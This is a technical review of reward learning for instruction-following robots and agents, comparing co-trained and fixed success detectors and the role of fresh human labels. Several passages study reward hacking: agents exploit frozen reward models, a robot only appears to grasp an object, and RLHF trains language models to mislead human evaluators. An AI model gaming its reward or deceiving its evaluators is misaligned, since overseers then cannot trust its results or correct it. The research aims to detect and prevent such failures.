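With added labels, VICE-RAQ succeeded every time at pushing, where VICE always failed. The labels were unnecessary for draping, where VICE already succeeded every time. Using all the attempts as negatives also helped, since RAQ, which does not do this, could not learn the bookshelf task at all with 75 labels. The results support using labels alongside co-training, but not as a replacement for it.

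With only ten trials, the difference between 60% and 100% could be luck, though the difference between 0% and 100% could not. The trials also don't show how much the results would vary if the robot trained again. The simulated cabinet-door task gives some idea of that variation. RAQ was as inconsistent as VICE from one training run to the next, while VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% in all five runs.

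VICE-RAQ only uses "yes" answers, so the 25 questions in the pushing task added at most 25 positive examples to the original 80. A comparison with VICE given 105 pictures from the start is missing, and it would show whether it matters that the extra examples came from the robot's own attempts. If VICE worked equally well with the larger set, the benefit would come from having more examples of success, and nobody would need to answer questions during training.

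Each detector also served a single task with no varied instructions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reuse what it learns in one task for another. At 50 questions per instruction, the 990 instructions in AGILE's first task would require 49,500 answers. A detector shared among instructions should need fewer, but the program would have to spread its questions across them. If it always asked about whatever scored highest overall, it might keep choosing instructions that the agent already follows well.

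### Fresh labels in preference learning

Research on human preferences provides more evidence about labelling during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without any examples of success. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the formula

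P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The policy trains on the predicted reward while new comparisons keep arriving.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the labels matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it. A program labeled them using the true reward, with 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

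Collecting labels only at the beginning is a weak alternative, however, because the clips came from an agent that had barely begun to learn. VICE's fixed classifier was weak for the same reason. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried a much stronger fixed model. They first trained agents on nine games with human demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons spread over all of training. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

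The frozen model had already learned from labels on a successful agent's attempts at every stage, but it did not produce significantly better results in any game than a model that was still learning. The results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. When labelling continued, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially if the labels contained errors, but new labels could close a loophole once it became common in the agent's behaviour.

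This result also bears on AGILE, whose frozen detector was still useful after the red squares became immovable. AGILE's policy had trained alongside the detector and only needed to adapt, whereas the new policy in Ibarz and colleagues' experiment trained from scratch and could explore in a different direction. A detector that has held up against one policy may therefore still have loopholes that another policy will find.

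Neither experiment shows that new labels were essential, because freezing the reward model withholds new attempts as well as new labels. A supporter of AGILE could reply that new attempts would have been enough if the model had been trained to treat them as failures. Ibarz and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. They generated extra comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip from a human demonstration was better than any clip from the agent's earliest attempts. This improved results in the three games where exploration is hardest but worsened them in Breakout, where the demonstrators had missed the best strategy. Without a person's judgement, the reward model could not learn that the agent could do better than the demonstrations.

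### Repeated rounds with language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same approach to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the effects of repeating this process. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on them, and used it to train a policy. A much larger model replaced the human judges and provided the true score.

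In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. The fourth reward model had four times as many labels as the first, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from newer labels or from more of them. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did substantially better than the first one, with no more data. Labels on a policy's recent answers were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on its original answers.

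The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that correcting the reward model did not always correct the policy. Restarting from the original policy in every round worked most reliably. Policies that continued from the previous round recovered poorly if they had already exploited an earlier reward model, partly because long training had left their answers with too little variety. VICE-RAQ never restarts its policy, so a robot that has learned to exploit a loophole might keep using it for some time after the detector has learned to reject it.

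In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the usual procedure with 200,000 labels, all collected on the original model's answers. Even with fresh labels, performance with earlier versions of this continuous updating collapsed after a certain amount of training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. A simulated judge both provided the labels and measured final performance, so the results cannot show whether the language model had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

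### Which attempts deserve a label

Part of Asghari and colleagues' gain came from asking the judge about uncertain cases, which seems to contradict Singh and colleagues. In Asghari and colleagues' method, a language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predict which of any two answers the judge will prefer, and the program asks the judge about the pair on which their predictions vary most.

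Earlier results with this kind of rule were discouraging. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which three reward models disagreed, which made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing clips at random.

The two studies measure uncertainty differently, which helps reconcile their findings. Singh and colleagues tested a rule that selects cases scored near 0.5 by one detector, so it will miss any loophole that the detector confidently accepts. Asghari and colleagues use disagreement among several networks, which can reveal such a loophole because the networks can disagree about an unfamiliar state even when each is confident. They also choose among answers that the current policy has just produced, so their questions concern behaviour that training is already reinforcing.

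*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) combines the two ideas and applies them to recorded behaviour. Its method, SURE, looks for states that the reward model is uncertain about and that are closely connected to states the model currently rates highly. According to the paper's analysis, labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the states that the best policy would visit. Closing loopholes requires a slightly different set of labels, covering the states that attract the current policy, whether or not the best policy would ever visit them.

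*AERO* (2026) also uses an outside judge only when its reward models disagree about which of two language-model answers is better. When they agree, their verdict is used as a label to train the policy but never the reward models, because learning from their own verdicts would gradually corrupt them. AGILE's filter carries some of this risk because it uses the detector's scores to choose which attempts the detector learns from.

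### What the labels cost

New human labels take people's time, but for simple judgements the cost is modest. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing. Ibarz and colleagues estimate 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 would take about nine hours.

Singh and colleagues needed far fewer labels because they also had examples of success, but someone had to be available for up to four hours to answer a question every two to five minutes. Ibarz and colleagues made labeling easier by having people label clips in batches about every six hours, but this left a new loophole uncorrected for longer.

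Human labels cost more when the judgement can't be made at a glance. Machine judges are cheaper, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that their labels can be brittle or exploitable, and automatic checkers exist only for some tasks.

### When people give the wrong label

A more serious reply is that people make mistakes too. Most of the evidence for fresh labels doesn't involve human error, because in the key comparisons by Christiano, Ibarz, Wolf, Asghari and their colleagues, the labels came from a program and were correct by definition. Real people did worse in several of Ibarz and colleagues' games. They mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, which mattered little in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

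Some labels were wrong because people tried to be helpful. Montezuma's Revenge doesn't deduct points for dying, but the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. These labels supplied new information about what the labeller liked to see rather than about the goal of the game.

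A policy can also learn behaviour that misleads the person giving the labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 article about Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A person who sees only the camera image has no more information than the detector and may approve the same loophole. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this problem theoretically and suggests modelling what the person believes about the parts they cannot see.

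VICE-RAQ would be particularly sensitive to such a mistake. Suppose a person wrongly says "yes" to the same loophole five times, adding five false examples to the original 80. The loophole's share of the positive examples rises from zero to 5/85, or about 6%. If it makes up 2% of the agent's attempts, an ordinary discriminator's ideal score for it rises from 0 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The detector would then reward the loophole, and later training on the agent's attempts could lower the score but never return it to zero. The query rule makes such mistakes more likely because it selects the failures that look most like success.

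Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong answers from language models before and after RLHF. In one test, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Training with a reward model that imitated human judgements of such answers raised approval by 6 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. On programming problems, where they had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

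The reward stayed fixed in these experiments, so they don't show what would have happened if the evaluators had provided new labels during training. But if a developer had asked the evaluators to label the trained model's wrong answers in the first test, they would have labeled about two thirds of them "correct". Adding those labels to the training data would have reinforced the misleading answers.

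On some questions, even experts disagree about what counts as success. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined expert ratings of AI answers about mental health. The intraclass correlation for how well the answers handled boundaries was 0.087, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn the habits of individual raters as much as the quality of the answers. Such disagreement will be rare for a goal like putting a mug on a coaster.

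More time can help human judges where a correct answer exists. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading test came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People can therefore judge such answers reliably, but each label requires several careful readers with enough time.

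## The view that the detector should be fixed or left out

If a reliable judgement takes several careful readers, it makes sense to collect such judgements once, train a detector on them and leave it fixed. The detector can then evaluate any number of policies without further human judgements.

A fixed detector is also easier to check. An engineer can measure its errors before any policy trains on it, and it does not change during training, whereas AGILE's co-trained detector sometimes became less accurate late in training. A fixed detector also scores all policies on one scale, which the ten separate detectors in AGILE's block-shape task could not do.

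When someone improves a shared detector with more data, every robot that uses it also benefits. *RoboReward* trained two vision-language models on about 45,000 scored robot videos. Most of the original recordings showed successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing videos with different instructions and cutting them short. Without these added failures, the smaller model's average error on a 1-to-5 scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Before any policy existed, the researchers could therefore supply much of what co-training is meant to provide.

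### How accurate fixed detectors are

The larger model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error of the 22 models in the *RoboReward* benchmark, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.91. The benchmark's tasks were different from those in RoboReward-8B's training data, but its videos came from the same collections.

It did much worse on a wider range of recordings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. Its measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%, and RoboReward-8B reached 62%. All five detectors specialised in robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

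Accuracy depended mostly on what the detector had to identify in the video. Detectors did well when they only needed to identify which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are in contact. Navasardyan and colleagues also read Gemma 4's reasoning and found that it tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. Cropping each video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

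Newer models are better on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model on about 52,600 recordings. On a robot that also appeared in the training data, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the model Chen started from and 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which saw fewer images of each attempt. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev fell to 78.2%, slightly below the starting model's 79.4%. Chen did not use RoboJev to train a policy.

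For training, the false positive rate matters more than overall accuracy. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on two sets of tabletop scenes arranged to include many kinds of failure. Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 10% of the failures as successes, and the older Qwen3-VL-8B accepted about 21%.

A detector with a 10% false-positive rate can give most of its rewards to failures, because a new policy fails most of the time. If the policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts and the detector accepts all 50 along with 10% of the 950 failures, 95 of the 145 rewards go to failures. To keep that share below a tenth, the detector could accept only about 0.6% of failures. Random errors would mostly slow learning, but the policy can exploit errors that are concentrated on one kind of failure.

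Engineers can lower the detector's false positive rate by raising the confidence it needs to report a success. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if its model gives "yes" a probability above 80%, which produced far fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no. A stricter threshold also rejects more real successes, so it helps only if false positives do more harm than false negatives.

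Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this on agents that follow written instructions in games. They built two faulty artificial detectors. One failed to reward some correct states, while the other rewarded all of them but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong places. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more. The comparison is slightly uneven because they removed rewards from a percentage of the correct states but added false rewards to the same percentage of the whole map, which contains many more places. They also acknowledge that their tasks, in which real rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the harm.

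Real detectors caused similar trouble. In the same games, agents rewarded by two fixed vision-language detectors scored 41% and 49% lower on average than an agent that received only a bonus for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues then corrected the reward without retraining the detector. Their rule gives a reward once, when the detector's score passes a strict threshold, and subtracts from it the share of steps on which the detector accepted the same instruction under the previous policy. If it accepted 40% of steps, the reward is 0.6 instead of 1. Like a co-trained discriminator, this rule gives less reward for a success that the agent reaches often. Combined with the exploration bonus, it raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.174 to at least 0.267. It made little difference in a navigation task. In the survival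 game Crafter, the agents still scored at most 13.1, compared with 19.7 with the bonus alone.

### Training robots on a fixed detector

The best evidence for fixed detectors comes from physical robots. *RoboReward* further trained a pretrained robot policy on two tasks absent from the detector's training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
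|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B achieved most of the improvement that human rewards did, and the gap could be chance because there were so few trials. In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies trained with that model. They conclude that an accuracy test is a good guide to how useful a detector will be.

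The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* show where that guide fails. Luo and colleagues found that RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. Robometer's recommended training procedure ends an episode once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

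The two findings are compatible. The simulated comparison used reward models at different stages of training, so their overall quality varied widely. Robometer detects well on average, but its errors are concentrated on a failure the policy already produces.

### Testing a detector on the policy's failures

Luo and colleagues therefore use their rule about which failures spread as a test. An engineer runs the starting policy once, labels each attempt by its outcome and checks whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so the engineer compares its score with the average over all attempts.

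| Fixed reward | Average score, wrong drawer | Average score, all attempts | Wrong-drawer rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Robometer on altered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |

The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040.

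The last row of the table shows a repair that leaves the detector unchanged. After each attempt, the program moves every object the instruction does not mention back to its starting position in the simulator, renders the images again, and has Robometer score them. Opening the upper drawer therefore no longer earns credit. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as when the reward was true completion. On a physical arm, policies trained with this repair had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. The repair requires training in a simulator that can put the objects back.

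The test can find a failure only if someone knows to look for it and the starting policy already produces it. A loophole that the policy starts exploiting halfway through training would not appear in the sample, and co-training is designed to fill this gap.

The mix of failures can also change when training doesn't reward the policy for exploiting the detector. Guan and colleagues trained a simulated arm to place a cube in a tray, using only the simulator's record of success, and had a fixed judge assess the attempts separately. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge wrongly accepted a cube still hanging from the gripper in 0.9% of all attempts, down from 5.0%. But it accepted 50.0% of the attempts that ended with a hanging cube, up from 31.1%.

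This happened because, from the camera's angle, the tray's rim hides the gap under a cube that the gripper holds below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. Training removed most of the failures in which the cube was held above the rim, so a larger share of the remaining failures had the cube below it. About half of the increase also appeared when the researchers refitted the policy to all its attempts, without selecting the successes.

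The judge's original test did not reveal this problem. The judge accepted none of the test failures for this task and camera position, because all the hanging cubes in the test images were above the rim. A fixed detector's published accuracy therefore applies to the failures in its test set, and a trained policy may fail in different ways. In this case the policy still produced fewer undetected failures overall, so the change in the kinds of failure would matter more to someone relying on the judge to catch the remaining errors.

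### Fixed discriminators for language models

A discriminator can also be fixed before policy training begins. Policy discriminative learning (POLAR), a 2025 method for language models, pretrains a reward model to recognise whether answers come from the same policy. During policy training, the reward model scores how close the current policy is to a target policy with the desired behaviour. It learns from differences among many policies, whereas AGILE's detector learns from one policy as it changes.

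The largest POLAR model, with 7 billion parameters, correctly predicted preferences between answers 81.0% of the time on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for earlier reward models. Training with POLAR rewards raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. But like AGILE's detector, POLAR measures resemblance rather than correctness.

*UniAPL* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2025) used a discriminator to keep a small language model close to a much larger teacher while it trained on instructions. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The discriminator scored how similar the answer was to the teacher's, from −1 to 1, and training also pushed the model to raise this score. The method's description gives an update rule for the language model but none for the discriminator. A later revision explicitly uses a fixed discriminator adapted from POLAR,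 which removes the need for co-training.

Adding the discriminator to reinforcement learning raised the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 74.1% to 79.6% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 86.9% to 88.2% for one with 4 billion. The gains were smaller, at 2.2 and 0.7 points, for models first trained on example answers. These results support using a discriminator alongside a checker, but they don't show whether the discriminator should be fixed, because Qian and colleagues didn't compare a fixed one with an updated one.

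### Learning success without a separate detector

Eysenbach and colleagues question whether a separate detector is needed. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a single classifier C(s, a) to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later. The policy chooses the actions that the classifier rates highest. As in VICE, people supply only examples of finished states.

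The classifier is set up so that C/(1 − C) equals the probability of success at a future step, with nearer steps counting more. Training maximises

(1 − γ) · E_examples[ log C(s, a) ] + E_attempts[ γw · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

where γ is the discount and w is the classifier's own estimate for the next state s′ and next action a′:

w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

The first term raises the classifier's output at the success examples, using actions drawn from the current policy because the examples contain none. The last term lowers the output for every step the agent has taken. The middle term offsets that reduction for a step if the classifier's output at the next step is high.

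Suppose the classifier estimates a 50% chance of future success from the next step, so w = 0.5, and γ is 0.99. If the current state is not a success, its target is γw/(1 + γw) = 0.495/1.495 = 0.33. This corresponds to a 49.5% chance of success, slightly less than at the next step. Repeated updates spread credit backwards from the finished states to the actions that lead to them. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when the classifier can store a separate value for every state and action.

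They also criticise VICE's classifier. If it learns to separate success examples from other states perfectly, its output gives the ratio

p(s | e = 1) / q(s) = p(e = 1 | s) · p_U(s) / ( p(e = 1) · q(s) )

where q(s) is how often s occurs among the other states and p_U(s) is how often the person who supplied the examples visited it. The second of these has nothing to do with whether s is a success. Imagine that a person puts 80% of objects on a shelf at eye level and 20% on a low shelf, and that both are always acceptable. If a robot uses the shelves equally often, the ratio is four times as high for the upper shelf. The robot would learn to prefer it, even if it is harder to reach.

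RCE has the same problem unless the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues state this assumption and argue that earlier methods relied on it without saying so. They also analyse a cautious version that assumes the worst about how often the person visited each state. Its best policy matches the state frequencies in the examples as closely as possible, much as in the adversarial game.

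RCE showed a similar effect when it kept collecting new attempts. In a simple navigation task with two groups of goal states, an agent trained on fixed, evenly spread data went to the nearer group, while an agent that kept adding its own attempts visited both. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the classifier's prediction for a goal state falls when the agent visits it often, which is the effect Xu and Denil object to in adversarial training. RCE removes the separate detector, but it still learns from the agent's attempts and can have the same problem.

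RCE outperformed its rivals on all seven simulated manipulation tasks, including bin picking and hammering, on which VICE made no progress. Versions of some rival methods with a frozen reward model did no better. RCE usually used 200 success examples, but 20 were enough for pushing an object and one was enough for opening a drawer. The bin-picking comparison is less even than the others because the researchers changed how RCE combined its two classifiers for that task, which substantially improved its result.

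With camera images, RCE learned to reach for objects of sizes that did not appear in the examples, and it was the only method to make progress at clearing an object off a table. None of the methods, including RCE, learned the image versions of the seven harder tasks.

Each classifier served one task and received no instruction. Adding the instruction as an input would be simple, but the classifier would still be harder to reuse than a goal detector because its predictions depend on what the current policy will do next and how the world responds. If some blocks became immovable, as in AGILE's reuse test, many predictions would be wrong even though the goals had not changed. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, which would make it hard to audit.

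### What would make co-training unnecessary

The case for fixing the detector depends on whether a fixed detector works as well as a copy that keeps learning from the policy's unlabelled attempts. In a fair test, both would start with the same examples and the same well-chosen failures, and each would train several new policies. If policies trained on the fixed copy succeeded as often and showed no greater rise in any kind of failure, updating would add nothing. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test and found that updating helped, but their updates included new labels for success.

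The policies would also need enough freedom to find new loopholes. The agents that exploited the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues were trained from scratch. A short run from a competent starting policy, like those in *RoboReward*, is a much easier test.

For instructed tasks, the scenes would need other objects on which the robot could perform the same action. Someone would then have to label the trained policies' remaining failures, because the tray experiment shows these can be harder to detect than the failures in the original test set. Robometer with altered images has come closest to passing. On the drawer task, it matched the true reward for both success and wrong-drawer failures, but Luo and colleagues did not compare it with a co-trained detector.

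## Whether the method works on instructions written by people

Most of the evidence for co-training comes from phrases that a program generated, as in AGILE's grid world, or from tasks with no instruction. Human instructions are harder to learn from, partly because people rarely word a request the same way twice. AGILE had about 130 positive examples per instruction at its best. DeepMind's Playroom study, which recorded people giving each other instructions in a virtual room, had fewer than two. A detector with so few examples has to reuse what it learned about the same words in other sentences. It can also lower its loss by memorising which sentence goes with which scene.

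### Rewards and policies in unfamiliar houses

An agent could also learn to follow instructions without a reward model, by copying demonstrations with a policy that turns words directly into actions. Fu et al. (2019) argued in *From Language to Goals* that a reward should transfer better to new environments than a policy. For "go to the fruit bowl", a reward only has to recognise a fruit bowl, whereas a policy needs a different route in every house.

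Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), fits a reward r to demonstrations by changing its parameters in the direction

Σ [ ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ*(s, a) ] · ∇r(o, a, c)

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and o is what the agent observes in state s. The term ρ_demo is how often the demonstrations visit s and take action a, and ρ* is how often the best policy for the current reward would do so. VICE's update has the same two parts but estimates the second from the policy's attempts. LC-RL trains in simulated houses with known layouts, so a planning algorithm can compute that part exactly, which removes the adversarial game. The finished reward needs only the agent's view and the instruction, so it also works in a house without a map.

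Fu, Korattikara and colleagues used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with ten demonstrations per task. A preset grammar generated the commands in the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", although the researchers describe them as natural language. The images also labelled the category of every object, so the networks did not have to learn what a cup looks like. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

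| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE, as reimplemented | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward model trained on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, LC-RL succeeded about four times as often as the copied policy. But its agent had a planner and a complete map of each new house, while the copied policy had neither. When Fu, Korattikara and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, LC-RL's success rate in new houses fell to 8.0%, slightly below the copied policy's.

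Poor exploration explains much of that drop, because even the model trained on the true reward reached only 9.2% with DQN. Adding hints computed from the optimal solution raised that model to 57.5%, but LC-RL only to 14.9%. The researchers suggest that LC-RL's reward function contains small spurious rewards. A planner ignores them because it can find the large reward at the goal, but a learning agent may never reach it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, but only for agents that can plan well.

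The learned reward functions also often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Exact planning finds the highest-reward behaviour at every update, so it should expose such a loophole as soon as exploiting it earns the most reward, but it did not fully remove this one.

GAIL with exact planning matched LC-RL on the training tasks and fell behind mainly in new houses. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues attribute the gap to the discriminator, whose scores are not a true reward. AGILE, which had to learn its policy with DQN, never completed a task that involved moving an object. Since GAIL, which is also adversarial, did so much better with a planner, learning the policy was probably a large part of AGILE's problem here.

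### Directions through real buildings

Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, tested the method on instructions written by people. They used Room-2-Room, which has 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings photographed from many viewpoints. Paid workers wrote three sets of directions per route, averaging 29 words each. One begins, "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room." At each viewpoint, the agent receives a panoramic image and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

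Their discriminator is the AIRL form that VICE also uses, with the instruction c as an extra input:

D(s, a, s′, c) = exp f / ( exp f + π(a | s, c) )

f = g(s, a, c) + γ h(s′, c) − h(s, c)

The policy trains on g alone. The h terms represent how promising a position is, so g need not include that information. Positive examples come from the human routes, and negative examples come from a buffer of the agent's own walks. An attention mechanism lets the networks change which words they weight most as the agent moves, which is useful when only one clause of a long instruction applies at a time.

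An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the route's end. The table shows averages over eight runs of a million interactions each. "Seen" buildings also appear in the training data, with different instructions.

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| LC-RL, adapted to learn by trial and error | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| AGILE, as reimplemented | 23.1% | 25.3% |
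| Basic adversarial method | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| With three relabelling steps | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| With further training in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1% |

The basic adversarial method beat imitation by less than a percentage point, and results varied by more than that between runs. So co-training a detector on the agent's attempts added almost nothing by itself on human directions. The adapted LC-RL differed from the basic method mainly in lacking attention, which lowered its score in seen buildings by nine points, slightly more than the relabelling steps later added.

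Zhou and Small suggest that AGILE did poorly because its all-or-nothing reward was too sparse, which is plausible for a task where the agent has to complete a long walk before getting any reward. But Bahdanau and colleagues had trained AGILE for 500 million steps in a far simpler world. The comparison shows that AGILE learns slowly on this task, but not how well it would do with more training.

The success measure checks only where the agent stops, so an agent that ignores the directions but happens to reach the right room by another route still counts as successful. A detector that strictly judged the whole route could therefore lower the measured success rate.

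### Writing new instructions for old walks

The improvement came from a second model, which takes a walk as input and writes directions for it. Zhou and Small trained this generator on the human routes. It includes a random component so that it can describe one walk in several ways, as different people would. They use it in three steps:

1. *Expert goal relabelling* writes two more instructions for each human route and adds them to the positive examples.
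2. *Hindsight goal relabelling* writes an instruction for a walk that the agent has just taken and adds the pair to the detector's positive examples.
3. *Hindsight goal sampling* gives these new instructions to the agent as exercises, so that it practises on more than the human directions.

The second step creates positive examples by pairing the agent's attempts with instructions that should describe them correctly. This reverses the relabelling that Żołna, Saharia and colleagues used in BabyAI, which created negative examples. If the agent is told to go to the kitchen but walks to a bedroom, the walk becomes a negative example for the kitchen instruction and a positive example for a new instruction that describes the way to the bedroom.

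Zhou and Small tested every combination of the steps in seen buildings. The table adds the share of generated text among the detector's positive and negative examples, calculated from the method's sampling rules.

| Steps used | Generated text among positives | Generated text among negatives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Expert relabelling | 67% | 67% | 45.0% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 50% | 0% | 42.7% |
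| Hindsight sampling | 0% | 50% | 39.9% |
| Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling | 67% | 83% | 44.4% |
| Expert and hindsight relabelling | 83% | 67% | 50.4% |
| Hindsight relabelling and sampling | 50% | 50% | 50.3% |
| All three | 83% | 83% | 53.0% |

Hindsight relabelling made results worse when used alone, because generated instructions then appeared only among the positives. Zhou and Small observed that the detector learned to recognise these instructions and rewarded them whatever the agent did. Half of the positives have generated text and none of the negatives do, so for a detector that looks only at the style of the text, the ideal score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 for generated instructions and 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 for human ones. Such a detector can separate many of its examples without considering the walk.

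This is the same fault as when a discriminator relies on lighting or gripper colour, except that the irrelevant cue is in the instruction. It did limited damage here because the agent still practised only on human instructions. When Zhou and Small added hindsight experience replay, which also trained the policy on its old walks under the generated instructions, success fell to 10.1%. The policy was then learning from rewards that barely depended on its actions.

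Hindsight sampling alone has the opposite imbalance. Generated text appears only among the negatives, so its ideal score is 0, and the agent has little to gain from practising on it. Using all three steps puts equal shares of generated text among the positives and negatives, so an instruction's style no longer indicates whether an example is positive.

However, balance is not enough, since expert relabelling alone is perfectly balanced and brought no improvement. Every combination that beat 50% included both hindsight relabelling and a way of putting generated text among the negatives. Zhou and Small credit the greater variety of positive examples, which helps the detector generalise.

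A second reason may be that, with hindsight relabelling, half of the positive examples are the agent's own walks, so the detector can no longer reject a walk just because it looks like the agent's. Relabelling also reduces the penalty for success that Xu and Denil objected to. If the agent followed the directions, the original and generated instructions should mean much the same thing, so the walk counts once as a failure and once as a success, which pulls its score towards 0.5 instead of 0.

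All of this depends on the generator describing walks accurately. If it writes "stop at the couch" for a walk that ended beside the chairs, the detector learns from a false positive. Zhou and Small measured how closely the generator's wording overlapped with human directions, and it did almost as well in unseen buildings as in seen ones. But overlap is a weak check on accuracy, because one wrong room can make a 29-word instruction false while barely changing its wording.

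### Practising where nobody has given directions

In unseen buildings, the three steps raised success from 30.8% to 35.7%. Zhou and Small then let the agent train in those buildings without human routes or instructions. A policy that had learned how people tend to walk, without knowing where they were going, produced 15,000 walks. The generator described each walk, and the method treated the walks and their descriptions as expert demonstrations. After another million interactions, success reached 49.1%, close to the level in seen buildings.

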